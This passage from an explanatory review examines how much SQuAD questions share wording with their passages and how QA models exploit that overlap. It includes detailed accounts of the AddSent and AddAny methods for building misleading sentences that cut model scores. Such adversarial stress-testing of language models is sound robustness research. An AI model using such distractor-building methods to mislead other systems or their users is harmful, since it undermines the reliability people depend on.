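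This 33-point gap is close to the smaller estimates for NewsQA, even though SQuAD and WikiQA both use Wikipedia and have similar chance levels. It is probably the best evidence that SQuAD questions share more wording with the text than questions written by people who haven't seen it. However, WikiQA questions are also shorter, at about seven words compared with ten, so they have fewer words to match.

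In WikiQA, whose questions come from searches, a program can find the answer sentence more reliably by its position than by its wording. Always choosing the first sentence is right 46.1% of the time, compared with 30.5% in SQuAD. Bonadiman and Moschitti suggest that people tend to search for general facts, which encyclopaedias put at the beginning. SQuAD's question writers had to ask about the whole paragraph, so their answers are more spread out.

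### Counting shared words directly

A seemingly simpler measure is the share of a question's words that also occur in the text. Hadar, Shubi and colleagues (2025), in *Decoding Open-Ended Information Seeking Goals from Eye Movements in Reading*, calculated this for SQuAD and for OneStop, a set of 486 multiple-choice questions on articles from the *Guardian*. They wanted to show that readers could not answer the OneStop questions just by matching words. Passage length and question length are both similar across the two datasets.

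| Share of the question found in the passage (%) | SQuAD | OneStop |
|---|---|---|
| All words | 53 | 46 |
| Content words only | 49 | 38 |
| Two-word sequences | 20 | 12 |

SQuAD has more overlap on every measure, but the difference for all words is small, at less than one word in a ten-word question. The larger difference for two-word sequences suggests that SQuAD's writers were also more likely to keep phrases intact.

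These figures cover the whole passage, so they do not show whether the overlap helps to locate the answer. For OneStop, Hadar and colleagues separately measured the overlap with the part of the passage that a reader needs to answer the question, which averages 32 of 109 words. About 34% of the question's words occur in that part and 28% in the rest. Hadar and colleagues conclude that the relevant text barely stands out. However, it stands out more than these percentages suggest, because the rest is more than twice as long and so has more chances to match. For content words, the shares are 29% and 15%. The study has no such breakdown for SQuAD.

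Comparing questions with their answer sentences can be misleading too. In *Analysis of Wikipedia-based Corpora for Question Answering*, Jurczyk, Deshmane and Choi (2018) found that on average 32.3% of the words in a SQuAD question occur in the answer sentence, compared with 46.7% for WikiQA. By this measure, WikiQA's search questions have more overlap than SQuAD's questions, even though word matching finds their answers only half as often. The SQuAD figure is also far below the one in *Learning to Ask*, so the two papers must have counted differently.

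One example is the WikiQA question "How long was I Love Lucy on the air?" Three of the five sentences in the passage contain the show's title, but the answer sentence refers to the show as "the black-and-white series" and gives the dates when it ran. The answer sentence shares only "on" and "the" with the question. A sentence about the show's ratings shares five words, so a word-matching program picks that one.

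Even when the answer sentence contains the title, the match is of little use if most of the other sentences contain it too. Such a match can still give a short search question a high share of its words in the answer sentence. Sentence retrieval is the better measure because it compares the answer sentence with the others.

This measure still cannot separate unavoidable overlap, such as the name of a Super Bowl, from words the question writer borrowed from the text. The comparison with search questions suggests that borrowing accounts for a substantial part of the 79.4%, but it does not show exactly how much.

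### Two sets of labels for SQuAD's questions

Trischler and colleagues also labelled 1,000 questions from each dataset by hand according to what a reader has to do to answer them. If a question fitted more than one category, they gave it the most difficult label.

| Label | Meaning | SQuAD (%) | NewsQA (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word matching | The question's important words occur near the answer | 39.8 | 32.7 |
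| Paraphrasing | One sentence says the same thing in other words | 34.3 | 27.0 |
| Inference | The reader must fill in missing information | 8.6 | 13.2 |
| Synthesis | The reader must combine several sentences | 11.9 | 20.7 |
| Ambiguous or insufficient | There is no answer, or no unique one | 5.4 | 6.4 |

The 39.8% for word matching is compatible with the Stanford group's statement that every question it examined diverged from its answer sentence, because the two groups used different standards. The Stanford group counted a difference in grammar as divergence, while the Maluuba team's word-matching label concerns only vocabulary. The Maluuba team's example of word matching is "When were the findings published?", with an answer sentence reporting that research findings "were published Thursday". A question that keeps all the important words of a sentence but rearranges them can therefore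 count as divergent for the Stanford group and as word matching for the Maluuba team.

The numbers are also compatible. The Stanford labels for synonyms, general knowledge, several sentences and ambiguity add up to 62.1%. Some questions had more than one of these labels, so at least 37.9% of the sample had none of them. Since every question diverged in some way, those questions must have differed from their answer sentences in grammar alone. The 37.9% figure is close to the Maluuba team's 39.8%, but this may be a coincidence because 37.9% is only a minimum.

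The labels are harder to reconcile with the retrieval results. The program finds the answer sentence for twice as many SQuAD questions as the team labelled word matching. It can do this because a paraphrased question usually keeps a few words from its answer sentence, and one rare word, like "Rankine" in the earlier example, can be enough to find it. On NewsQA, though, the program's success rate (35.4%) is close to the share of questions labelled word matching (32.7%), so it seems to find the answer sentence for few of the paraphrased questions there.

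The share of questions labeled as word matching is only 7 points higher in SQuAD, while isf accuracy is 44 points higher. The labels describe how a question relates to the text around its answer, but retrieval also depends on the competing sentences. This again suggests that some of the retrieval gap comes from repetition in news articles, and not only from what the question writers had seen.

### From the sentence to the answer

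A program that has found the right sentence still has to choose a span within it, and a baseline tested by Rajpurkar and colleagues shows how much this matters. For every candidate answer, the baseline counts the words and two-word sequences that the question shares with the rest of the candidate's sentence. It keeps the candidates with the highest count and chooses among them with a simple sliding-window matching method from the MCTest paper. Its F1 on SQuAD was about 20, compared with 4 for random guessing.

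The Elway question shows why overlap is of limited help at this stage. The answer sentence includes the phrases "John Elway", "victory" and "General Manager", none of which shares a word with the question. Removing any one of them leaves the overlap unchanged, so all three tie. To break the tie, a program has to identify at least that the question asks for a person.

The logistic regression model, which scored an F1 of 51.0, had some information of this kind, such as which types of phrase tend to answer which question words. Since it chose the correct sentence 79.3% of the time, and an answer from the wrong sentence usually scores close to zero, its average F1 within correct sentences must have been about 64. It did best where a passage has few plausible candidates, with an F1 of 72.1 when the answer was a date and 31.2 when it was a verb phrase. The Stanford group concluded that most of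 the difficulty in SQuAD was in finding the exact span. However, part of the model's difficulty came from its design, because it considered only spans that form a grammatical unit, and 22.7% of the correct answers do not.

Later models were much better at choosing the span. Min and colleagues tested two neural networks on SQuAD with the whole passage and with only the answer sentence, training each network separately for each condition. With the whole passage, the networks had F1 scores of 79.9 and 83.1. With only the answer sentence, they scored 84.3 and 85.1, so the weaker network gained 4.4 points and the stronger one gained 2.0.

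The researchers looked at 50 questions that the stronger network got wrong on exact match even with the right sentence. In 58% of these cases, its answer was correct but did not match the reference word for word. In another 34%, the question or the sentence had a complicated meaning. One such question asks how many times the Denver defence forced the quarterback Cam Newton into turnovers. The correct answer is three, but the sentence also includes the number of times the defence sacked him, seven, which is the same type of answer.

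By 2018, the networks could usually pick a suitable span from the right sentence on SQuAD, and their scores dropped only slightly when they had to find the sentence themselves. Finding the sentence was a much larger part of the task on NewsQA, where the weaker network scored 63.8 with the whole article and 75.5 with only the answer sentence.

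## How models used shared wording and were misled by it (2017)

Word matching finds about four in five of SQuAD's answer sentences, but this does not show that the leaderboard's top neural networks found them that way. Two studies in 2017 examined whether they did. Researchers in Berlin built a network around a simple matching rule, and it did almost as well as the best systems. At Stanford, Jia and Liang added misleading sentences to the passages, and the average F1 of sixteen systems fell by more than half.

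### A network built around a simple rule

Most question-answering networks of 2016 had an elaborate component for comparing each word of the question with each word of the passage. Their designers seldom checked how well a network would do without it. In *Making Neural QA as Simple as Possible but not Simpler*, Weissenborn, Wiese and Seiffe (2017) set out to build a network without this component. They started from the rule of thumb of choosing a span of the right answer type that is close to many of the question's words.

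Their example is the question "When did building activity occur on St. Kazimierz Church?" According to the passage, building activity occurred in numerous palaces and churches. A later sentence lists the best examples with their dates: Krasinski Palace (1677–1683), Wilanow Palace (1677–1696) and St. Kazimierz Church (1688–1692). A reader has to combine the two sentences to understand why the last dates are the answer. The rule selects the same dates without using the first sentence, because "when" calls for a time and "1688–1692" is the time right next to "St. Kazimierz Church".

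The first program they built follows the rule almost literally. It scores every span of up to ten words by adding two numbers. One reflects how well the span and the few words around it fit the type of answer the question asks for. The other reflects how many question words occur within 5, 10 and 20 words of the span. The program mostly ignores word order, but it reached an F1 of 56.2 on the development set, five points more than the Stanford group's logistic regression.

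Their main system, FastQA, uses a recurrent neural network that processes the passage word by word in both directions and builds a numerical representation of each word in its context. FastQA compares these representations with a single summary of the question to predict where the answer starts and ends. The design doesn't require FastQA to follow the rule, but the system also receives two extra numbers for every passage word that make the rule easy to learn.

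### The word-in-question features

Weissenborn and colleagues call these two numbers word-in-question features. The first is binary:

binary(x) = 1 if the passage word x also occurs in the question, otherwise 0

The second feature is weighted. It allows for near matches and counts rare words more heavily. It relies on word vectors, which are lists of a few hundred numbers that represent words, with similar lists for words that people use in similar ways. For a question word q and a passage word x, the program first calculates their similarity:

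sim(q, x) = v₁q₁x₁ + v₂q₂x₂ + … + vₙqₙxₙ

Here q₁ to qₙ and x₁ to xₙ are the numbers in the two vectors, and v₁ to vₙ are weights that the program learns during training. Each question word then has one unit of weight to distribute over the passage, and the most similar passage words get the largest shares:

share(q, x) = exp(sim(q, x)) / (sum of exp(sim(q, y)) over all passage words y)

The feature adds up the shares that a passage word gets from all the question words:

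weighted(x) = sum of share(q, x) over all question words q

If only identical words counted as similar, this would reduce to a simple fraction:

weighted(x) = (number of times x occurs in the question) / (number of times x occurs in the passage)

In the earlier question about the quarterback who was 38 in Super Bowl XXXIII, "Super" occurs once in the question and three times in the passage, so each occurrence in the passage gets 1/3. "XXXIII" occurs once in each, so it gets 1. The feature therefore gives more weight to rare words, much as isf does. It uses learned similarities rather than only exact matches, so it can also give some weight to "churches" when the question has "church".

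### What the features added

The table shows how FastQA's scores on the development set rose as the researchers added components.

| Version | F1 | Exact match |
|---|---|---|
| No word-in-question features | 58.2 | 48.7 |
| Binary feature only | 71.8 | 62.3 |
| Weighted feature only | 73.8 | 64.3 |
| Both features | 74.9 | 65.5 |
| Both features, plus word vectors based on spelling | 76.3 | 67.6 |
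| The same, plus a component for detailed comparison | 78.3 | 69.9 |

The binary feature only marks which passage words are in the question, yet it raised F1 by 13.6 points. The two features together raised it by 16.7. The component added in the last row, which is like those in more complex systems, raised it by only 2.0 points.

On the test set, FastQA had an F1 of 77.1 at the end of December 2016. BiDAF, a well-known network with a detailed comparison component, had 77.3, and R-Net, the best single system on the leaderboard, had 77.9. FastQA also ran about twice as fast as the two more complex networks that the researchers timed. When they compared FastQA with its own extended version, the extended version correctly answered 589 questions that FastQA got wrong, and FastQA correctly answered 415 that the extended version got wrong. The two groups of questions did not differ in length, question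 type or the reasoning they required.

FastQA also did well on NewsQA, which the Maluuba team had designed to resist word matching. Its F1 of 55.7 on the test set was about seven points above the team's best result. The program that followed the rule almost literally scored 37.6 on the NewsQA development questions, compared with 56.2 on SQuAD. So the rule alone is much less useful on NewsQA, but a network with the same two features can still outperform more complicated ones.

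Weissenborn and colleagues examined some of FastQA's answers to SQuAD questions by hand to see whether it had learned the rule. The rule covered 44 of 50 correct answers, and they attributed 35 of 55 errors directly to it. They concluded that FastQA, and probably other networks with similar scores, mostly learn to match the type of answer and the surrounding words.

The errors are better evidence for this than the correct answers. The right answer in SQuAD is usually a suitable phrase near the question's words, so a system that reads properly would also give many answers that fit the rule, but there would be no reason for it to make the rule's mistakes. When asked which religion the Yuan dynasty discouraged in order to support Buddhism, FastQA answered "Tibetan", which comes directly before "Buddhism" in the passage. The correct answer was "Taoism". However, the sample is small, and the rule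 doesn't define how close an answer must be to the question's words. The researchers judged for themselves which answers fit the rule, and did not check how often it would fit another system's errors.

### Knowing the question is not a shortcut

DrQA, presented in *Reading Wikipedia to Answer Open-Domain Questions* (Chen, Fisch and colleagues, 2017), shows a similar dependence on the question's words. Its reading component is a recurrent network much like FastQA, and it relates passage words to the question in two ways. First, three binary features indicate whether a passage word matches a question word exactly, when lowercased, or when reduced to its dictionary form. Second, the aligned question embedding averages the question's word vectors, giving more weight to words similar to the passage word. This embedding can connect "car" with "vehicle", for instance.

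The researchers removed parts of the input in turn and measured F1 on SQuAD's development set:

| Input to DrQA's reading component | F1 |
|---|---|
| Everything | 78.8 |
| Without the exact-match features | 77.3 |
| Without the aligned question embedding | 77.3 |
| Without both | 59.4 |

Removing either the exact-match feature or the aligned embedding lowers DrQA's score by 1.5 points, but removing both lowers it by 19.4, so each can evidently make up for most of the loss of the other. The aligned embedding also picks up identical words, since they are similar, so the small drop without the exact-match feature doesn't mean that DrQA could manage without identical words. Without both, DrQA scores close to the 58.2 that FastQA gets without its own features.

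Without the features, the networks process the passage with no information about the question, which comes in only at the end. They are like someone who reads a paragraph once, puts it away and is then asked about a detail. Any competent reader needs to know the question while looking for the answer, so the drops in score can't be read simply as the share that comes from a shortcut.

Weissenborn and colleagues attribute the gain from the binary feature to the network having to retain less. Without the question, a network has to keep track of everything around each word, since any of it might matter. Access to the question lets it keep only related information and replace details with categories. If the question mentions one person, for example, the network can record that this person appears at a certain point in the passage and drop the name.

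The experiments show that information about shared words is very useful, but not how the networks use it. A network could use the question's words to find the relevant part of the passage and then interpret it, or it could return the nearest phrase of the right type. Testing a network on passages in which another sentence resembles the question without answering it would show which method it uses.

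### How AddSent builds a misleading sentence

Jia and Liang made such passages by adding one sentence to the end of each original, keeping the question and the correct answer the same. They wanted to know whether a model can tell a sentence that answers the question from one that merely shares words with it.

Researchers had already misled image classifiers by changing pixels too slightly for people to notice, so those classifiers were too sensitive to changes that didn't matter. Jia and Liang suspected that reading models had the opposite weakness, which they called overstability. A small change of wording can completely change what a sentence means without changing an overstable model's response. For example, "Tesla moved to the city of Chicago in 1880" and "Tadakatsu moved to the city of Chicago in 1881" differ by only two words, but the second is not about Tesla.

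Their main method, AddSent, has four steps. The example is the question "What ABC division handles domestic television distribution?"

1. Change the question so that the new sentence cannot answer the original one. The program replaces nouns and adjectives with their opposites, and names and numbers with words that have similar vectors. "ABC" becomes "NBC" and "domestic" becomes "foreign".
2. Choose a fake answer of the same type as the real one. The researchers had prepared one fake answer for each of 26 types. Here it is "Central Park".
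3. Turn the altered question and the fake answer into a statement, using about 50 grammatical rules. The result is "The NBC division of Central Park handles foreign television distribution."
4. Have five online workers correct the sentence independently, and three others remove any versions that are ungrammatical or that contradict the correct answer.

This leaves up to five sentences for each question. AddSent tries each one on the model and keeps the one that leads to the worst answer. If no sentence passes the last step, the passage stays as it was.

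The finished sentences often keep much of the question's wording. The one about NBC contains four of the question's seven words ("division", "handles", "television" and "distribution"). In a sample of 100 sentences that had misled a model, 75 had a changed name, 33 had a word replaced with its opposite and 17 had a changed number or date, with some having more than one of these changes. The researchers found that only one of the 100 could count as answering the question, because the program had replaced "Muslim" with "Islamic". Seven had small grammatical errors.

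They also tried three variants:

- AddOneSent adds one of the approved sentences at random, without trying them on the model first. Every model gets the same sentence.
- AddAny adds ten words that need not form a sentence. It starts with random common words and goes through the ten positions, trying out 20 other common words and all the question's words in each. It keeps whichever word lowers the model's expected F1 most, and goes through the positions several times unless the model's answer is already completely wrong.
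- AddCommon works like AddAny but chooses only from common words, without adding the question's words to the list.

### What happened to the scores

Jia and Liang ran the tests on 1,000 development questions. They used all four methods on two networks, Match-LSTM and BiDAF. They tested each network as a single model and as an ensemble, which combines the predictions of several copies. The table shows the F1 scores.

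| Passage | Match-LSTM, single | Match-LSTM, ensemble | BiDAF, single | BiDAF, ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 71.4 | 75.4 | 75.5 | 80.0 |
| AddOneSent | 39.0 | 41.8 | 45.7 | 46.9 |
| AddSent | 27.3 | 29.4 | 34.3 | 34.2 |
| AddCommon | 38.9 | 51.0 | 41.7 | 52.6 |
| AddAny | 7.6 | 11.7 | 4.8 | 2.7 |

They then ran AddSent and AddOneSent on twelve more systems that they had not used while developing the method. Across all sixteen systems, average F1 fell from 75.4 to 36.4 under AddSent, and none was robust to it. When the four networks studied in detail answered a question exactly right without the added sentence but wrongly with it, they took the wrong answer from that sentence in 96.6% of cases.

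The sixteen systems average 46.6 under AddOneSent, so most of the damage does not depend on choosing the worst sentence for each model. Sentences that AddSent chose to mislead one model also misled others. Those chosen for the single Match-LSTM reduced the BiDAF ensemble to 39.1, compared with 46.9 for random sentences. AddAny's word lists were less effective against other models. The lists that reduced the BiDAF ensemble to 2.7 left both versions of Match-LSTM at about 50. AddAny probably exploits peculiarities of each network, whereas AddSent seems to exploit a weakness they share.

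Shared wording explains only part of the models' fragility, though. AddCommon does not deliberately use the question's words, yet it lowered the four networks' average F1 from about 76 to 46.1. Allowing the search to use the question's words as well lowered the average by a further 39 points, to 6.7. Because the two searches were otherwise the same, this is some of the clearest evidence in the study that the question's wording itself misleads the models.

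### People and the added sentences

For the test to be fair, the added sentence should not mislead people. Jia and Liang tested online workers, who had an F1 of 92.6 on the original passages, 89.2 under AddOneSent and 79.5 under AddSent.

Much of the 13.1-point drop in human scores under AddSent comes from the way the test counts mistakes. A different group of three workers answered each version of a question, and AddSent counts the worst result. If every group had a 5% chance of making a careless mistake, the chance that at least one of five groups made one would be 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%, even if the added sentences had no effect. When people got a question wrong under AddSent after getting it right before, they had chosen words from the added sentence in only 27.3% of cases.

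AddOneSent avoids this problem and gives a better comparison. People lost 3.4 points and the sixteen systems lost 28.8 on average.

### Which questions the models still got right

Jia and Liang also compared the questions that a model answered exactly right both before and after AddSent with those it got exactly right before but wrong after, and found two notable differences.

The BiDAF ensemble was harder to mislead when the original passage repeated part of the question word for word. Of the questions it still got right, 41.5% shared a four-word sequence with that passage, compared with 21.0% of those it got wrong.

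They were also harder to mislead on short questions. Questions of eight words or fewer made up 32.7% of the ensemble's successes and 11.8% of its failures. AddSent always changes at least one word. In a long question, this leaves many other words in place, so the added sentence still resembles the question. In a short one, it may remove the only important word. To the question of how Kenya curbs corruption, one worker's version responds that "Tanzania is curbing corruption", which shares very little with the question. (In that case, the model was misled anyway and answered "corruption".)

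Question length doesn't explain the result for four-word sequences. A longer question contains more of these sequences and so has more chances to share one with the passage, but the models' successes had more matches even though their questions were shorter.

Both results fit the idea that models choose between the true sentence and the added one by how closely each resembles the question. Models do well when the true sentence closely resembles the question or the added one does not. But these are only correlations. Questions that repeat the passage's wording may be easier for other reasons, such as asking for something the passage states plainly.

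### The quarterback question again

The passage on Super Bowl 50 shows that this resemblance can also come from similar words. When asked for the name of the quarterback who was 38 in Super Bowl XXXIII, the BiDAF ensemble correctly answered "John Elway". After Jia and Liang added the sentence "Quarterback Jeff Dean had jersey number 37 in Champ Bowl XXXIV" to the passage, the ensemble answered "Jeff Dean".

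A program that picks the sentence with the highest isf score would not have made this mistake. With four sentences in the passage instead of three, the word weights change slightly:

| Words in the question | Sentences that contain them | Weight of each word |
|---|---|---|
| the, Super, quarterback, in, Bowl | three of four | ln(4/3) = 0.29 |
| is | two of four | ln(4/2) = 0.69 |
| of, who, was, 38, XXXIII | only the true answer sentence | ln(4/1) = 1.39 |

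The true sentence contains all of these words except "quarterback" and scores 8.78. The added sentence shares only "quarterback", "in" and "Bowl" with the question and scores 0.86, no higher than the first sentence of the passage, which just introduces Peyton Manning.

The BiDAF ensemble must have responded to something else. "37" differs from "38", and "Champ Bowl XXXIV" from "Super Bowl XXXIII", but they are the same kinds of expression and have similar vectors. AddSent chooses its replacement names and numbers for this similarity. The added sentence also puts the word "quarterback" directly before a person's name, while the true sentence never calls Elway a quarterback. A loose version of the FastQA rule, picking a person near words similar to the question's, could easily lead to Jeff Dean.

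This example shows that a neural network could be misled even where counting identical words would have found the right sentence. The network had learned a looser kind of matching, which helps with paraphrases but is less able to tell one number or name from another. One example doesn't show that simple word matching generally resists AddSent. Most of the added sentences probably share more words with the question than this one does, and the score of the Stanford group's logistic regression, which relied heavily on shared words, fell from 50.4 to 23.2.

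### Training on misleading sentences

Models might fail on such sentences because they have never seen any in training, so Jia and Liang tried adding some to the training data of the single BiDAF model. They generated a misleading sentence for every training example but left out the workers' corrections, which would have cost too much. They then trained one network on both the original and the altered examples, and another on the original examples alone.

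| Test passages | Trained on original examples | Trained on original and altered examples |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 75.8 | 75.1 |
| AddSent | 34.8 | 70.4 |
| Modified AddSent | 34.3 | 39.2 |

Retraining doubled the network's F1 under AddSent and hardly changed its score on ordinary passages. The researchers then modified AddSent by putting the extra sentence at the beginning of the passage instead of the end and using different fake answers, such as "Charles Babbage" instead of "Jeff Dean". On this modified version, the retrained network scored only about five points higher than the original one.

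The model had apparently learned to ignore the last sentence and to reject the usual fake answers. These new shortcuts work because of how AddSent makes its examples. The researchers changed the position and the fake answers together, so we can't tell which shortcut mattered more. A high score on a test like AddSent is good evidence of careful reading only if the model hasn't trained on that test's sentences.

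### Later models

The 2017 results describe the networks of 2017. Bowman (2021), in *The Dangers of Underclaiming*, complained that researchers kept citing them as if they applied to current systems. One prominent paper from 2020 used them to support a claim about "current deep learning systems" in general. By then, most leading models had first trained on large amounts of unlabelled text, which none of the models in the original study had done. Bowman set the best 2017 system beside two newer ones:

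| Passages | ReasoNet ensemble (2017) | BERT-Base (2018) | XLNet-Base (2019) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 81 | 87 | 89 |
| With AddOneSent | 50 | 72 | 77 |
| With AddSent | 39 | 64 | 69 |

The gap between model scores and a perfect AddSent score narrowed from 61 points to 31 in two years. Miller and colleagues also ran the two tests on 93 systems from the SQuAD leaderboard and got higher scores still. An XLNet entry with an F1 of 95.1 on ordinary questions scored 76.5 under AddSent. People scored 79.5, though that figure is too low for the reasons above. Under AddOneSent, the same entry lost 11.6 points, more than three times as many as people did.

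Newer small models still lose a good deal of accuracy. Roy Choudhury and Rajasingh (2026), in *Adversarial Question Answering Robustness*, tested two sizes of ELECTRA, a network from 2020, after ordinary training on SQuAD. The larger model, with 110 million parameters, fell from 85.5 to 68.9 on exact match, and the smaller one, with 14 million, fell from 78.2 to 54.0.

Other tests show that extra text can also distract the large language models behind chatbots. In *Seemingly Plausible Distractors in Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2024), OpenAI's GPT-4 (2023) lost 14 points of F1 when researchers added four plausible but irrelevant paragraphs to questions that require information from several places. *NanoKnow* (2026) reports that the language model nanochat answers SQuAD questions less accurately when the prompt contains an unhelpful document as well as the one with the answer. Neither experiment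 compared distracting texts that share many words with the question to texts that share few, so they show that irrelevant text can lower scores but not that shared wording is the cause.

### What a worst-case score says about an ordinary one

Unlike an ordinary SQuAD score, an AddSent score counts only the worst result for each question:

AddSent score = average over all questions of the lowest F1 across the approved sentences

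The 39-point gap between the two scores doesn't measure how much of the ordinary score comes from a shortcut, because the two scores measure different things. SQuAD's own passages rarely contain a sentence that mirrors the question except for a changed name or date, so a model that relies on resemblance will be right on most of SQuAD. Its ordinary score accurately measures how often it is right there, but doesn't show that it would do equally well on text full of similar statements, such as a list of football results or a set of contracts.

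A failure under AddSent also does not show that the model had used a shortcut on the original passage, because AddSent tests the effect of adding a misleading cue, not of removing a helpful one. A model might understand the sentence about John Elway reasonably well and still give too much weight to a new sentence about another quarterback. Such a model would probably have coped with an ordinary question that shared few words with its answer.

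What a low score means also depends on how hard the test searches for failures. Bowman points out that if a model makes any errors, it will score zero on a test made up only of the questions it got wrong. He was writing about tests built by people looking for a given model's errors, but the argument also applies to AddAny, which keeps changing words until the model fails or the search reaches its limit. The average score of 6.7 on AddAny shows that misleading word lists exist for nearly every question, but it is weak evidence of how often a model would come across one. AddOneSent is the most informative of the four tests on this point because it chooses its sentences without reference to the model.

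Despite these limits, the worst-case tests reveal differences that ordinary scores hide. In Miller and colleagues' results, systems with better ordinary scores generally did better under AddSent too, by about 1.5 points for each extra point of ordinary F1. But a straight line based on the ordinary scores accounts for only 73% of the variation in AddSent scores and 79% in AddOneSent scores, compared with 89% to 99% for the new questions the same researchers collected on Wikipedia, news, Reddit and Amazon texts.

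Individual systems could be far from the line. A version of BiDAF with added components and a version of a network called Reinforced Mnemonic Reader had nearly equal ordinary F1 scores, 87.4 and 88.1. Under AddSent, the first scored 43.7 and the second 64.8.

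## How much of the score depends on shared wording (2018–2022)

Jia and Liang's misleading sentences cut the average model's F1 by more than half, but ordinary SQuAD passages rarely contain such sentences. To find out how much shared wording adds to an ordinary score, other researchers compared groups of SQuAD's own questions and found a much smaller effect. If half of SQuAD's questions had shared few words with their passages, BERT-base, the smaller of the two main BERT models, would have scored roughly four points lower on exact match. That figure is uncertain, partly because questions that share few words with the passage may be harder for other reasons.

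### Easy and hard questions

In *What Makes Reading Comprehension Questions Easier?* (2018), Sugawara, Inui and colleagues used two rules of thumb to separate easy questions from hard ones. They tested BiDAF, one of the networks Jia and Liang had misled, on SQuAD's development set.

BiDAF can sometimes answer a question from only its first few words. One passage, about the film *Spectre*, contains a single date, November 2014. BiDAF gave that date when asked "When did hackers get into the Sony Pictures e-mail system?", and it gave the same answer when it saw only the word "When". Across the whole set, its F1 was 77.2 with the full question, 44.6 with the first four words, 25.0 with the first two and 14.9 with only the first.

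For the second rule, the researchers dropped common words, reduced the rest to their stems, and picked the sentence that shared the most words with the question. That sentence contained the answer for 76.3% of the questions, close to the 79.4% that the Maluuba team got with isf.

They called a question hard if BiDAF scored nothing on its first two words and the answer lay outside the most similar sentence.

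| Questions | Share of the set (%) | Exact match | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 100 | 67.9 | 77.2 |
| Answer in the most similar sentence | 76.3 | 71.4 | 80.6 |
| Answer elsewhere | 23.7 | 56.6 | 66.4 |
| Hard | 15.7 | 38.7 | 45.2 |

The 32-point drop in F1 on the hard questions overstates the effect of shared wording, because the first rule selects questions partly by BiDAF's failures. If BiDAF can answer a question from two words, it can usually answer the full version too, so removing those questions lowers the average score however the remaining ones are worded.

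The third row of the table avoids this problem. BiDAF's F1 was 14.2 points lower when the answer was outside the most similar sentence than when it was inside. But BiDAF still scored 66.4 on the questions with answers outside that sentence, and a program that always answered from the most similar sentence would have scored close to zero on them. So BiDAF must have been doing more than counting identical words.

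Sugawara and colleagues warned against deleting the easy questions to make a harder test, since this could create new biases. For example, if the answer were never in the sentence most similar to the question, a model could learn to rule that sentence out. Instead, they wanted dataset builders to keep the two rules in mind while collecting questions.

### Withholding the question or the passage

Kaushik and Lipton (2018), in *How Much Reading Does Reading Comprehension Require?*, tested how well models do when either the question or the passage is useless. For the question test, they paired each passage with a random question. For the passage test on SQuAD, they replaced each passage with random words and scattered the answers to its questions among them. They used QANet, a leading SQuAD network at the time, for SQuAD, and other networks for older datasets. The SQuAD figures in the table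 are F1 scores and the others are accuracy in percent.

| Dataset | Full input | Question only | Passage only |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | 79.1 | 4.0 | 14.8 |
| CNN news articles | 77.8 | 25.6 | 38.3 |
| Who-did-What (news articles) | 67.0 | 41.8 | 52.2 |
| Children's books, missing verbs | 52.5 | 55.7 | 36.0 |

On the questions about children's books, the network scored slightly higher without the story than with it. Networks given only part of the input did much worse on SQuAD than on most of the other datasets, and Kaushik and Lipton called SQuAD unusually carefully designed.

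However, this test cannot detect lexical overlap, because overlap is between a question and a passage, and removing either one removes it. A program that only matched words would also fail with a random question, since the question's words would match the wrong part of the passage or none of it. The low scores show that models can't get far on SQuAD with the question or the passage alone, which is what one would expect if the artefact lies in the words the two share.

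### Splitting the questions by overlap

Shinoda, Sugawara and Aizawa (2021), in *Can Question Generation Debias Question Answering Models?*, sorted the questions directly by their question-context lexical overlap, or QCLO:

QCLO = (question words that also occur in the passage) / (all words in the question)

QCLO includes common words such as "the" because these can also help to locate an answer. One passage describes the iPod as a respected entertainment device that has also been accepted as a business device. The question "Aside from recreational use, in what other arena have iPods found use?" shares four of its 14 tokens (words and punctuation marks) with the passage, so its QCLO is 0.29. BERT-base answered "entertainment" instead of "business".

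The researchers divided the questions at a shared-wording score of 0.3 and compared exact match above and below it. Stanford keeps the official test set private, so the researchers took their test questions from an existing split of the public data.

| Model and question set | QCLO above 0.3 | QCLO of 0.3 or less | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base, development | 80.74 | 72.31 | 8.4 |
| BERT-large, development | 87.06 | 78.72 | 8.3 |
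| BERT-base, test | 73.22 | 70.88 | 2.3 |
| BERT-large, test | 79.33 | 77.93 | 1.4 |

The larger model scored higher in both groups, but on the development questions the gap between the groups was almost the same for both models. The small gap on the test questions is more puzzling. It arose because BERT-base scored 7.5 points lower on high-overlap test questions than on high-overlap development questions, but only 1.4 points lower on low-overlap ones.

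### What a different mix of questions would do

Shinoda and colleagues did not estimate how much the shortage of low-overlap questions raises the overall score, but their results are enough for a rough calculation. BERT-base's exact match on all the development questions was 80.35. If s is the share of low-overlap questions, then

72.31s + 80.74(1 − s) = 80.35

s = (80.74 − 80.35) / (80.74 − 72.31) = 0.046

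So only about 4.6% of the questions have low overlap, and the BERT-large scores give almost the same share. If the two groups were equally common, and the model did as well on each as before, BERT-base would score

(72.31 + 80.74) / 2 = 76.5

This is 3.8 points below its actual score. Even if every question had low overlap, the loss would be only 8.0 points. On the test questions, the same calculation gives a loss of 1.0 point for an even mix.

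A different calculation, based on BiDAF's results, gives a similar figure. If half of the answers had been outside the most similar sentence, instead of 23.7%, BiDAF's F1 would have been 73.5, which is 3.7 points lower. Both calculations use an even mix as the standard, which is arbitrary because nobody knows the right proportion.

The estimate of four points is also imprecise. The development set has only about 500 low-overlap questions, so chance could move the score on them by about four points in either direction. The true gap on that set could plausibly be from 4 to 12 points. For BERT-base on the test questions, the range is from slightly below zero to about 6 points.

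QCLO is a fairly blunt measure too, because it compares the question with the whole passage. Another question about the Super Bowl passage is "Prior to Manning, who was the oldest quarterback to play in a Super Bowl?" Its QCLO is 0.88, so it counts as a high-overlap question. But many of the shared words are in the sentence saying that Manning is the oldest quarterback to play in a Super Bowl, and BERT-base took its answer from that sentence instead of giving the correct answer, John Elway. Because the high-overlap group includes questions like this, the gap may understate how much overlap helps when the shared words are in the sentence that contains the answer.

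The calculation also assumes that additional low-overlap questions would be like the few already in SQuAD. Miller and colleagues showed that such an assumption can fail badly. They tried to explain why models did worse on their new questions about news, Reddit posts and Amazon reviews by measuring the models' scores for each type of reasoning and reweighting them by how common each type was in the new sets. This accounted for practically none of the drop.

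The four-point loss from reweighting is much smaller than the losses in worst-case tests such as AddSent, which lowered BERT-Base's F1 by 23 points in Bowman's comparison. Reweighting only makes a helpful cue less common, so it is the better guide to how much an ordinary score would change with less overlap. AddSent's larger drop shows how easily someone could mislead the model, because the test adds a misleading cue to the passage.

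### Other reasons why a question may be hard

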